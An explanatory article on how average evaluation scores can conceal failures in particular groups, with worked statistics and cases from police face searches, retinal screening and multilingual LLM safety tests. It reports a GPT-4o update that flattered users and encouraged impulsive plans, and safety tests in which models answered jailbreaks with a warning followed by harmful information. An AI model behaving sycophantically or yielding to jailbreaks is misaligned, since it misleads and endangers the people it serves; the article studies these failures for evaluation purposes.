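# How Aggregate Evaluation Metrics Can Hide Localized Failures of Deployed AI Systems

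## What can an average score hide?

An aggregate metric is one number that summarizes how an AI system performs over many cases, such as the share of exam questions a chatbot answers correctly or the share of tumors an image classifier finds in a year's scans. Developers use these metrics to compare versions of a system, buyers use them to choose between products, and regulators use them to decide whether a product may be sold. But an average doesn't show where the failures occurred. A system that is right 95% of the time may fail everyone one time in twenty, or it may work for nearly everyone and always fail for the patients of one small hospital.

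Statisticians encountered this problem long before machine learning, mostly in work with maps and censuses. Geographers found that their results changed with the size and boundaries of the areas into which they grouped people, which they call the modifiable areal unit problem. Political scientists tried to work out how individuals had voted from district totals alone, which is called ecological inference. Survey agencies needed poverty figures for counties where they had interviewed only a few people, so they developed small-area estimation, which also uses information from other areas. This work bears on AI evaluation because estimating how well a system works in Swahili is much like estimating how many people in a county are poor.

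A *case* is one use of the system, such as on a single question, scan or patient. Its *label* is the graded outcome, such as correct or incorrect, and a *metric* is a rule for turning outcomes into a number. A *reporting unit* is the kind of category for which an evaluator publishes results, such as region, language, hospital or age band. A *group* is the set of cases or people within one category, so if the reporting unit is language, the Swahili cases form one group. A *disaggregated evaluation* reports performance separately for each group. A *localized failure* is poor performance concentrated in an identifiable part of the cases or people the system serves.

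Wrong labels can hide a model's errors. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) pointed out in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* that researchers who build medical datasets often count patients who never had a diagnostic test as free of the disease. If doctors test one group less often, a model that misses the disease in that group's untested patients is scored as correct, and no way of averaging the scores will reveal the error.

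According to *KAISEN* (2026), which describes an auditing procedure for clinical risk models, most evaluation pipelines report aggregate figures, add subgroup analyses inconsistently and rarely track gaps between groups over time. When an audit finds no disparity, there may be none, the auditor may have examined the wrong features, or the group may have been too small for a disparity to show. The audit's output looks the same in each case. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that in simple cases even the best possible predictor can be expected to perform differently across groups, so a gap alone is not enough to judge a system.

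### How badly can one group fare?

For error rates the arithmetic is short. Suppose every case belongs to exactly one group. Write $w_g$ for group $g$'s share of all cases and $e_g$ for its error rate. The overall error is then

$$E = \sum_g w_g\, e_g ,$$

a mean of the group errors in which each group counts in proportion to its share. This is an identity, true of any system and any way of dividing up the cases.

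It puts a ceiling on the damage in any one group. No term in the sum can be negative, so a single term $w_g e_g$ cannot exceed the total $E$. Dividing by the share gives $e_g \le E/w_g$, and since no error rate exceeds 100%,

$$e_g \le \min\left(1, \frac{E}{w_g}\right).$$

If a system's overall error rate is 5%, its error rate can be as high as 10% on a group that makes up half the cases, and as high as 50% on a group that makes up a tenth. If a group makes up a twentieth of the cases or less, the system could fail on every one of them.

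Suppose a system fails on 500 of 10,000 cases, and 200 of the cases (2%) come from one small group. All 200 could be failures. The other 300 failures would then fall among the remaining 9,800 cases, an error rate of 3.06%. The system would be about 97% accurate for most users and would fail every time for the small group, but a developer who looked only at the total would see 95% accuracy.

Reducing the overall error rate lowers the highest error rate a group could have, but only if the group's share of the cases is larger than the overall error rate. At 1% overall error, the system could still fail on half the cases in a group that makes up 2% of the total, and on every case in a group that makes up 0.5%. Dividing the cases more finely produces more groups small enough to fail completely. Ten regions, five age bands and two sexes make 100 groups, which average 1% of the cases each. At 5%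 overall error, the system could fail on every case in up to five groups of average size if it made no errors on the rest.

The same arithmetic sets a minimum error rate for large groups. In the example, a group holding 98% of the cases must have an error rate of at least 3.06%, because the remaining 2% of cases can account for at most two of the five percentage points of total error. A total therefore narrows the possible error rates for the majority considerably, but leaves those for small minorities almost unrestricted. The limits can be tighter when totals exist for many districts with different mixes of people. These limits show only which error rates are possible, so finding out whether the small group really fails requires checking labels from that group.

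Averages matter most when people use them to choose between systems. Suppose a hospital chain compares the system above with a rival that has a 6% error in every group. The first system has the lower average error, 5% to 6%, but choosing it over the rival would raise the small group's error from 6% to 100%. Something similar happens with real models. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi on her group's finding that the model with the best average could be the worst one for 6 to 75 percent of the data in a new setting. That result involves a change of setting as well as an average, so it differs from the hospital example, but it does show that the model with the best average may not be the best choice for most of the people it goes on to serve.

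### Averages over cases and averages over groups

The mean above weights every case equally. An evaluator can also compute a result for each group and average those results equally, regardless of group size.

A customer-service assistant might receive 90% of its requests in English and 10% in Swahili, and succeed on 95% of the English requests and 60% of the Swahili ones. The average over cases is then 91.5%, and the average over groups is 77.5%. Both are correct, but they measure different things. The average over cases is the chance that a randomly chosen request succeeds, which a manager needs to predict tomorrow's number of complaints. The average over groups is the expected success rate in a randomly chosen language, which is more useful for judging whether the product works across its languages. Neither average shows how badly the assistant performs in its worst language, and the figure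 to report for that is the lowest group result, 60%.

How far apart the two averages lie depends on whether large groups do better than small ones. With $K$ groups, writing $s_g$ for group $g$'s success rate,

$$\text{case average} - \text{group average} = K \cdot \mathrm{Cov}(w_g, s_g),$$

where the covariance runs over the groups. In the example it is 7 points, and twice 7 is the 14-point gap. The averages agree exactly when group size and performance have no linear relation. That is rarely a safe assumption, since the groups with the most cases in use tend also to be the ones with the most training data.

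Benchmarks differ in which average they publish. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do production work, scores each task from 0 to 100. When a task combines several kinds of check, its score is typically a weighted average of the sub-scores, with weights that the benchmark's designers chose with experts in the field. A domain's score is the plain mean of its task scores, and the overall score is the plain mean of the six domain scores, so each domain counts equally however many tasks it has. If one domain had five tasks and another thirty, a task in the smaller domain would count six times as much toward the overall score.

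Weighting domains equally keeps a small domain from disappearing in the overall score, but it doesn't reveal a failure there. An agent that scores 96 in five domains and 0 in a sixth still has an overall score of 80. A domain's score can hide a failure in the same way, because it is itself an average over tasks, and so can the score for a single task. This also applies to group results in a disaggregated evaluation. A score of 60% for Swahili is still an average over dialects, topics and users, so the ceiling from the previous pages applies to it too.

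### When every group gets worse and the total improves

Weights that follow the traffic have a further consequence, which shows up over time. Suppose the company updates the assistant. Success in English falls from 95% to 94% and in Swahili from 60% to 58%. Meanwhile the traffic changes, from 90% English and 10% Swahili to 97% and 3%. Before the update the total was

$$0.90 \times 95 + 0.10 \times 60 = 91.5\%,$$

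and afterwards it is

$$0.97 \times 94 + 0.03 \times 58 = 92.9\%.$$

The assistant got worse in both languages and its overall score went up by 1.4 points.

This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that comes out the same way in every group is reversed in the pooled data. It can happen only when the mix of groups differs between the two things being compared. If only the success rates change and the traffic stays the same, the total drops from 91.5% to 90.4%. The shift in traffic then raises the total by 2.5 points, because a larger share of requests arrives in English, which the assistant handles well. The reversal doesn't require an extreme shift. With the new success rates, any English share above about 93.1% puts the total above its old value.

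The 92.9% figure correctly shows that a larger fraction of requests succeeds than before, but it is the wrong number for judging the update because the mix of requests also changed. A fair comparison holds that mix constant, as demographers do with age when they compare death rates between a young country and an old one. If the groups' weights are fixed, a decline in every group must lower the average. With equal weights, for example, the average falls from 77.5% to 76%.

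Why the traffic shifted may be the more important question. The company may have advertised in an English-speaking country, or Swahili speakers, whose requests failed two times in five, may have stopped using the product. In the second case, the failures raised the overall score by driving away the users they affected, and each further departure would raise it a little more.

### Metrics that come with other weights

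So far the weights have been shares of cases. That works for accuracy and any other metric that averages a separate score for each case. Many common metrics use only some of the cases, so their weights are different.

A case is *positive* if the thing the system looks for, such as a tumor, is present, and *negative* if it is absent. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the system flags. Overall sensitivity is the average of the groups' sensitivities, weighted by each group's share of the positive cases, not its share of all cases. The maximum possible failure rate in a group therefore depends on its share of the positives. For example, if a group contributes 10% of the patients in a screening program but only 2% of the tumors, a system with an overall sensitivity of 95% could miss every tumor in that group. Calculating the bound with the 10% share would wrongly suggest that the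 system misses at most half of them.

Statisticians call a measure *collapsible* over a set of groups when its pooled value is a weighted average of the group values. The weights that do the job for some familiar metrics follow directly from their definitions:

| Metric | What it measures | Weight of each group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, error rate | share of cases right or wrong | share of all cases |
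| Brier score | mean squared distance between predicted probability and outcome | share of all cases |
| Sensitivity | share of positives that the system flags | share of positives |
| Specificity | share of negatives that the system leaves alone | share of negatives |
| Precision | share of flagged cases that are positive | share of flagged cases |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity | share of (flagged cases + positives) |
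| Balanced accuracy | mean of sensitivity and specificity | no weights work in general |
| AUC | ranking of positives above negatives | no weights work in general |

Precision and F1 are unusual because the weight they give each group depends on how many cases the system flags in it. A group with very few flags therefore has almost no influence on overall precision, even if most of those flags are false alarms. An evaluator cannot calculate overall precision from each group's precision and number of patients alone.

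Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Multi-domain performance analysis with scores tailored to user preferences*, represent a system's performance in each domain as a probability distribution (for a classifier, a normalized table of right and wrong predictions) and then mix these distributions. Only some scores, when computed on the mixture, equal a weighted mean of the same scores in the separate domains. These include a continuous family of scores indexed by the user's preferences, for which the correct weights also change with those preferences. Which domain is the most difficult, or the bottleneck, therefore depends on what the user cares about.

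Balanced accuracy illustrates the problem in the last rows of the table. Suppose group A has 90 positives and 10 negatives, group B has 10 positives and 90 negatives, and the system distinguishes people only by group, flagging everyone in A and no one in B. Within A, its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as flipping a coin. Within B, the two figures are reversed and balanced accuracy is again 50%. When the groups are pooled, the system flags 90 of the 100 positives and only 10 of the 100 negatives, so its balanced accuracy is 90%. No weighted average of the group scores could give 90%, because both are 50%.

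Averages of signed quantities can mislead even when the weights are simple. If a model predicts a 10% risk for everyone in two equally large groups, and 5% of the first group and 15% of the second fall ill, the average predicted and observed risks are both 10%. The model overstates the first group's risk by a factor of two and understates the second group's by a third, but the two errors cancel in the average. Error rates cannot cancel this way, and the ceiling derived above always holds for them.

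### Ranking within groups and between them

Most of the metrics in the table depend on a threshold above which the system flags a case. In *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025) reviewed the fairness metrics proposed for clinical prediction and criticized an overreliance on threshold-dependent ones. The published version covers 63 metrics from 42 studies, according to the Institut national du cancer's listing. The usual way to avoid choosing a threshold is to use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, abbreviated AUC or AUROC.

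The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A model that ranks perfectly has an AUC of 1, and one that scores at random has 0.5. The AUC's behavior under pooling matters in medicine because *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), guidance in *The Lancet Digital Health*, lists it among the measures that every validation study should report.

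Because the AUC compares *pairs* of cases, it involves pairs whose members come from different groups, and these belong to no single group's result. Write $p_g$ for group $g$'s share of all positives and $q_h$ for group $h$'s share of all negatives. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \sum_g \sum_h p_g\, q_h\, \mathrm{xAUC}_{g,h},$$

where $\mathrm{xAUC}_{g,h}$, the cross-group AUC, is the chance that a positive from group $g$ outranks a negative from group $h$. When $g$ and $h$ are the same group, this is the ordinary within-group AUC.

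Consider two groups of 100 people each. In group A, 10 people are positive; in group B, 50 are. The score is the same for everyone in A, and the same, but higher, for everyone in B. It encodes group membership and nothing more. There are 60 positives and 140 negatives, which makes 8,400 pairs:

| Positive from | Negative from | Pairs | Chance of correct order | Pairs credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
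| A | A | 900 | 0.5 | 450 |
| B | B | 2,500 | 0.5 | 1,250 |
| B | A | 4,500 | 1 | 4,500 |
| A | B | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | **All** | **8,400** | | **6,200** |

The model ranks no better than chance within each group, yet its overall AUC is 6,200 divided by 8,400, or 0.74, which many people would consider usable. Its ranking would be useless to a doctor in a clinic that serves only group A.

The problem gets worse as the number of groups grows. With $K$ groups of equal size and equal rates of positives, only one pair in $K$ has both members in the same group. For twenty such hospitals that is 5% of the pairs, so the overall AUC depends almost entirely on comparisons between patients of different hospitals, which no doctor at any of them has to make. *Your 85 AUC Is Probably a Lie (Here's the Math)*, a forum post from the software vendor Pega, describes the same effect outside medicine,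 with a set of models that have no discriminative power but a pooled AUC of 0.85.

The overall AUC can also be lower than the AUC within each group. Suppose the model ranks perfectly within each of the same two groups of 100, but every score in A is higher than every score in B. The model then correctly ranks all 3,400 within-group pairs and the 500 pairs with a positive from A and a negative from B, but it incorrectly ranks all 4,500 pairs with a positive from B and a negative from A. The overall AUC is 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

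One response is to drop the cross-group pairs and average the within-group AUCs, and Pega reports a weighted average of this kind. This still requires choosing between weighting by cases and weighting by groups. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows that, in tasks with several classes, weighting each class's AUC by its number of positives gives the same answer as the plain mean only if the number of positives and the AUC have zero covariance across classes, the same condition as for success rates above. The weighted average also changes when the number of positives in one class increases, unless that class's AUC already equals the average. An average of AUCs weighted by positives can therefore rise while every AUC in it falls, as happened with the assistant's overall score.

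Dropping the cross-group pairs hides errors in comparisons between groups, which a hospital makes every day if it treats the patients with the highest scores regardless of group. With the flawless model in the example, it would treat every healthy person in A before any sick person in B. Chang and colleagues therefore track two gaps, one between the within-group AUCs and one between the two cross-group AUCs. The second gap is a measure from Kallus and Zhou (2019). For the score that encodes only group membership, the within-group gap is 0 and the cross-group gap is 1, the largest possible.

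With $k$ groups there are $k^2$ within-group and cross-group values, nine for three groups and a hundred for ten, and few readers will study a hundred numbers. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) instead propose one *group-level* AUC per group, computed over all pairs in which at least one member belongs to the group. They also define a group-level version of the concordance index, a relative of the AUC for data on when an event happens. The concordance index is the chance that the person whose event comes first had the higher predicted risk.

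They tried the new measures on PREVENT, an equation that predicts the ten-year risk of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease, using American health records. The test set held 166,088 people, of whom 2,934 had such an event during follow-up. Some of the results:

| Group | Concordance, within group | Concordance, group level | AUC, within group | AUC, group level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.790 |
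| White | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.789 |
| Asian | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.785 |
| Public insurance | 0.683 | 0.630 | 0.676 | 0.825 |

Within groups, PREVENT ranks Black, White and Asian patients almost equally well. In the group-level columns, Asian patients differ clearly from the other two groups, and Hispanic patients from everyone else. An evaluator who computed only within-group values, which Wang and colleagues call the common approach, would have seen no difference by race or ethnicity worth reporting. But for insurance, within-group concordance already showed a gap of 0.104 (0.683 for public and 0.787 for private), which widened to 0.186 at the group level.

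The direction of the differences is harder to interpret. Asian and Hispanic patients have the highest group-level concordance but the lowest group-level AUC. Patients with public insurance do poorly on one measure (0.630) and very well on the other (0.825). The paper calls the two patterns "related but not identical", which understates the reversal. The within-group values hardly differ between the two analyses, so the disagreement must come from the cross-group pairs. The study is good evidence that within-group values leave something out, but it does not settle which patients PREVENT serves worse.

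The group-level AUC also calls for caution because it is itself an average, over two directions of comparison that can differ as much as any two groups. In the example with two groups of 100, the score that encodes only group membership earns credit for 4,950 of the 5,900 pairs that involve someone from group A. That gives A an excellent-looking AUC of 0.84, even though the score cannot tell any two people in A apart and ranks every sick member of A below every healthy member of B. The AUC is high because 4,500 of the pairs compare a healthy member of A with a sick member of B, and the score gets all of them right. For a handful of groups, the full grid of cross-group values is short enough to print. In this example, it would show a 1 for sick members of B against healthy members of A, and a 0 for sick members of A against healthy members of B.

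## Where have good averages concealed failures in use?

### Face searches by British police

British police forces can compare a photograph of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop's camera, with about 19 million pictures in the Police National Database of people they have detained. They run about 25,000 of these searches a month. In December 2025, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test gave a single figure for the software's performance. The software found the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the database.

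The details are in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, had photographs of 401 people aged 12 to 76, recruited through acting agencies and the police cadets, and about 180,000 real custody pictures to search through. In 3,513 searches the person in the photograph also had a picture in the collection. The share of these searches that returned the right picture is the *hit rate*. In another 3,914 searches the person had no picture there, so anyone the software returned was the wrong person. The share that returned somebody is the *false-match rate*. Both rates depend on the threshold, the similarity score above which the software reports a match. At a threshold of 0.8 the results were:

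| Group | People | Hit rate | False-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 99.2% | 3.0% |
| Asian men | 45 | 99.6% | 5.3% |
| Black women | 60 | 99.4% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 51 | 98.9% | 0.4% |
| White women | 82 | 98.6% | 0.1% |
| White men | 86 | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| **Everyone** | **401** | **99.0%** | **2.7%** |

The Home Office's headline figure is a hit rate. Hit rates for all six groups, defined by sex and ethnicity, are within one percentage point of each other, and the rate for Black women is slightly better than the overall rate. Breaking down the headline figure would therefore not have revealed the failure, which is in the false-match rate. Overall, 2.7% of searches produced a false match, but there were almost none for White people and one in every ten searches for Black women.

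A false match in this kind of search harms someone in the database, not the person in the photograph. The wrongly matched person may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with, and usually belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the photograph.

The laboratory tested similar numbers of people from each group, which made the failure easier to see. Real searches are unlikely to be so evenly split. In the arrest figures the laboratory used for comparison, Black women make up 1% of arrests and White men 69%. If searches followed the arrest figures, the false-match rates in the table would average about 0.55%, a fifth of the published 2.7%, while the rate for Black women would still be 9.9%. A random sample of 401 arrests would have contained only about four Black women.

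The laboratory also calculated, at a threshold of 0.7, whom the software wrongly puts at the top of its list. Black women make up 37% of these people when each group has the same number of searches, and 9% when the searches follow the arrest mix. The laboratory concluded that the mix of photographs can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does. That is right about who ends up on the lists, but 9% is still about nine times Black women's share of arrests.

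In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the journalists Wilding and Boffey reported that at certain settings the system produces false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for White women. That ratio is 9.9% divided by 0.1%, and the divisor is very uncertain. The rate for all White people was 0.04% with a standard error of the same size, which is what a single false match would produce. One more or one fewer would change the ratio enormously. The rate for Black women comes from only 60 people, but its standard error of 2.6 points still puts it between about 5% and 15%. The gap is therefore real and large, but the factor of 100 is too imprecise to rely on.

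The rates in police work could well be higher. The real database is about a hundred times the size of the test collection, so each search has many more chances to turn up a similar-looking wrong face. The test photographs were also mostly sharp and well posed, unlike many camera stills.

### The choice of threshold

A higher threshold removes the false matches, at the price of missing more of the right people:

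| Threshold | Hit rate, everyone | Hit rate, Black men | False matches, everyone | False matches, Black women | False matches, White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 95.3% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 98.9% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

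Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey, who had seen National Police Chiefs' Council documents. The council ordered forces to use a higher threshold but reversed the order the following month, after forces complained about getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

Part of that loss must have been wrong matches, which the police were better off without. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lowered the hit rate by only seven points. But the test used good photographs, and a high threshold may reject many more of the right people when the images are poor camera stills. The council's documents give the number of searches with a possible match, which doesn't show how much of the loss was wrong matches and how much was correct ones.

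The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold the police now use. In the laboratory's results, the hit rate reaches 99% only at a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. If the Home Office's headline figure of "over 99%" describes the setting in use, the false-match rate for Black women at that setting was roughly 10% or more. That is hard to reconcile with the Home Office's description of the problem as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

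Its main answer to the finding was that people check the software's results. A trained user and an investigating officer must both look at each possible match and treat it as a lead that needs other evidence. The police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the system. The inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and that officers had relied too heavily on a match in a small number of cases, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of The Guardian's coverage. Wilding and Boffey found that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people officers have questioned after a false match.

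The software's maker, Cognitec, offered a different remedy. It told Biometric Update that the police were using an old version and that later versions had much less bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office chose to buy another company's algorithm.

### Harms that nobody measured

The hit rate excludes every search in which the right person is absent, so breaking it down further could not have revealed the false matches. In the police case, reporting only the hit rate therefore left out the harm entirely. An overall false-match rate would have included the harm but hidden most of it in an average.

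When OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, the only evaluation problem was a missing measurement. The company released the update on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the standard tests had looked good and that users who compared the update with the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided whether a model could be released measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based on the positive results.

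A breakdown by group probably would not have caught this. People tend to like flattery even when it is bad for them, so the users who were harmed most may have been among the most satisfied. If OpenAI had split its users by country, age or language, approval might still have risen in every group.

This suggests that we can tell the two problems apart by asking what the published metric would be for only the people who were harmed. If it would be poor, the average was hiding them, and the remedy is to report the metric by group. If it would still be good, the metric doesn't capture the harm, and someone has to design a new one, as OpenAI did when it added tests for sycophancy to its release process. The police needed both to publish a different metric and to break it down by group.

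The distinction matters because both remedies cost money, and an organization can easily pay for the wrong one. A company that responds to a scandal by publishing separate satisfaction scores for forty countries may learn nothing about the harm, despite all the work involved. A new metric can also hide failures in a particular group. For instance, the average rate of sycophancy could be low even if the rate is high in conversations with people in a mental health crisis.

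### Safety tests in ten languages

Governments found a similar mixture when they jointly tested language models. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests, which were run by AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. They gave Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models that anyone can download, up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. Some prompts asked for help with crimes, breaches of privacy or violations of intellectual property. Another 251 were *jailbreaks*, which try to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Human graders who knew the languages judged an answer acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm.

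One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. Broken down by language, the results looked only somewhat uneven. The better model stayed above 80% in every language and the weaker one above 60%, and both stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of their English results.

The serious failures appeared when the evaluators split the results by both language and type of harm. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreaks acceptably. A single score for a whole language can hide this. Jailbreaks were 36% of the full set of prompts, so a model that handled 50% of them acceptably and 95% of everything else would still score 79% for the language.

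On privacy, however, English answers were acceptable less often than those in the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, since the best score among several languages will partly reflect luck. Still, the result is a reason to look for problems in English too, rather than treat it as the safe baseline.

With 251 prompts, chance in which prompts were chosen could shift the figure of about half by roughly six points either way, which is too little to explain such a low result. Translation is a bigger worry. Some translated prompts kept English names or references that made little sense in the new language, and a clumsy jailbreak doesn't test a model in the same way as a good one. Most languages had few graders, and the published results come from a single run. Both models also date from 2024, so their scores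 are a poor guide to current systems.

The exercise also showed how automatic grading can hide a local failure. The evaluators had another language model grade the same answers and compared its verdicts with those of the human graders. The two disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. Jailbreaks produced the most disagreements in every non-English language in which the evaluators tested them. Often the answer opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the automatic grader accepted it. An evaluator who relied on that grader could report results for every language and type of harm and still miss failures, because its labels are least reliable in the areas where the tested models perform worst.

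The Canadian team that examined Cantonese judged both models' safety to be reasonably good. But it had translated only the prompts on privacy, sensitive information and intellectual property, so it never tested jailbreaks, the weakest category in the exercise overall. Averaging did not hide a failure in this case, and nobody can tell whether there was one until someone translates the missing prompts.

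Vij and colleagues responded with advice, mostly about method. They recommended adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally, running each test several times, and having more people check the grades. Because they withheld the results for the named models, someone who wants to use Gemma 2 in Korean cannot find out whether it was the model that failed.

### Breakdowns that found no important gap

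People with diabetes can lose their sight to retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, so Britain's health service regularly photographs their eyes to check for it. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and Owen (2025) tested whether commercial software could do the first round of checking, using 1.2 million images from a screening program in North East London, one of the largest and most diverse in the country. The images came from over 200,000 screening visits, and the study compared the software's results with the verdicts of up to three human graders, according to pharmaphorum's *Platform tests commercial algorithms for NHS use for bias*.

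The systems rarely missed medium-risk or high-risk disease, and the researchers found that they performed equitably across population subgroups. The study had a real chance of detecting a localized failure because it was very large, its patients were varied, and finding bias was one of its aims. The average was a fair summary of how often the systems made the most dangerous error, missing serious disease.

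The same study did find gaps in false alarms. Among patients with no visible retinopathy, the rate at which the software raised an alarm ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%, and the difference between subgroups within a single company's system ranged from 0.5 to 44 percentage points. Whether a 44-point gap matters depends on what follows an alarm. The researchers propose sending the images to a human grader, in which case false alarms mostly take up graders' time. If an alarm led straight to a hospital referral, it would be wrong to call that system equitable, because patients in the affected group would bear much more of the burden.

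The good results also cover only the companies that agreed to be tested. AOP's *UK researchers test performance of AI algorithms* (2025) reported that the researchers invited 25 companies and eight accepted. The other 17 may have had ordinary commercial reasons for not taking part, but a company that suspected a weakness would have had an additional reason.

The replacement for the police software did even better. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same 401 people and the same groups. Within a range of thresholds, the new algorithm found the right person every time and never returned a wrong one, so there was no gap between groups. Differences appeared when the laboratory moved the threshold well outside that range. For example, at a setting that found 95% of the right people overall, the hit rate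 was 90.2% for Black women and 95.3% for Black men.

An earlier test of another company's software, NEC's NeoFace, had a similar result. The police science service's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* lists no demographic variation for searches of stored photographs. Computer Weekly reported that in live use, where cameras scan a crowd, more Black people than Asian or White people had false matches once the threshold dropped to 0.58 or below. Together, these tests indicate that the gap in the police database was specific to one product at one range of settings, and that better software could avoid it.

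However, a perfect score on a small group does not rule out errors. If none of 60 randomly chosen people has a false match, the true share of people who would have one could still be almost 5%. The 60 Black women in the test were not a random sample, and the new system will also have to work with a larger database and worse photographs. In March 2026, Home Office minister Jones told Parliament that the government had committed £26 million to the new service and that police would test it in operation in the coming months (Jones, 2026, *Police*).

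The laboratory's definition of fairness also makes tests with fewer people easier to pass. It counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. Even the old software meets that standard for false matches at a threshold of 0.85, where the rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White people, because the test included too few people to establish a difference of that size. A report that finds no gap should therefore state how large a gap the test could have detected.

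### Who chose the reporting units, and when?

In the police and language tests, breaking results down by only one characteristic would have shown only part of the failure. The false-match rate was 3.8% for women and 5.5% for Black people, but 9.9% for Black women. The rate for Black people as a whole was lower because it included Black men, whose rate was 0.4%. For the language models, showing the full failure required breaking results down by both language and type of harm.

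The evaluators chose these units before anyone complained about the failures they found. The Home Office commissioned its test in the winter of 2023, and Wilding and Boffey report that its own tests in 2022 had already found more false matches for women than for men. The laboratory picked the three ethnic groups because they are the largest in the national population and in arrest records. It gave no separate results for the 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity. The institutes chose languages for which they had fluent speakers, which is sensible but leaves out most of the world's languages. Evaluators can also use only recorded categories. The volunteers in the face test had stated their ethnicity, but American tax returns do not ask for race.

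OpenAI did not measure sycophancy in its release tests for the GPT-4o update, and the problem became clear only after the update reached the public. It was noticed fairly quickly because the people who received the flattering answers could read them and post them online.

Someone whose picture comes up in a police search has no such opportunity. In the coverage that Bot Mutiny summarized, Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said that police were not logging their searches, so people could become suspects without learning why. Complaints would be a poor way to find this kind of failure, because the people affected would have to know that a search had taken place and notice that it went wrong more often for people like them.

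Although the units were chosen early, the public did not get the results until December 2025. Police chiefs had known them since September 2024, and for most of that time the police went on using the lower threshold. The data protection regulator, the ICO, was in regular contact with the Home Office about such systems but heard of the bias only about a week before the public did. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced government plans for an independent watchdog.

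## How much does the result depend on where the group boundaries are drawn?

The police test exposed the false matches because the laboratory treated Black women as a separate group. Every evaluator has to choose group boundaries, and there are usually many defensible ways to divide regions, ages and dates. Geographers have studied how much this choice affects results for ninety years.

### The Iowa experiment

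Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, traces research on this problem back to Gehlke and Biehl. In 1934 they measured the correlation between juvenile delinquency and monthly rents across census areas, then merged the areas into fewer, larger ones and measured it again. The correlation tended to get stronger as the number of areas fell, even though the underlying data stayed the same.

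In 1979 Openshaw and Taylor named the problem and gave its best-known demonstration. They took two figures for each of Iowa's 99 counties, the Republican share of the 1968 presidential vote and the share of residents over 65. Across the counties, the correlation between the two was 0.3466, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation. They then combined the counties into larger zones, often six. Some of their maps were real proposals, such as the congressional districts each party wanted, and thousands more were random. The correlation changed from map to map, although the votes and ages stayed the same.

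Repeating the experiment with people over 60 gives a correlation of 0.22 across the counties. Over 1,000 random maps with six connected zones, the correlation averages 0.59 and ranges from −0.36 to 0.99. With 48 zones, the range narrows to 0.04 to 0.50. *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics* reports that artificial data on the same county map behave similarly, so the result isn't peculiar to Iowa's voters.

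This is the modifiable areal unit problem, or MAUP, and it has two parts. The *scale effect* is the change in results from merging units into fewer, larger ones. The *zoning effect* is the change from moving boundaries while keeping the number of units the same. In the repeated experiment, the rise in the average correlation from 0.22 to 0.59 is a scale effect, and the spread from −0.36 to 0.99 among maps with six zones is a zoning effect.

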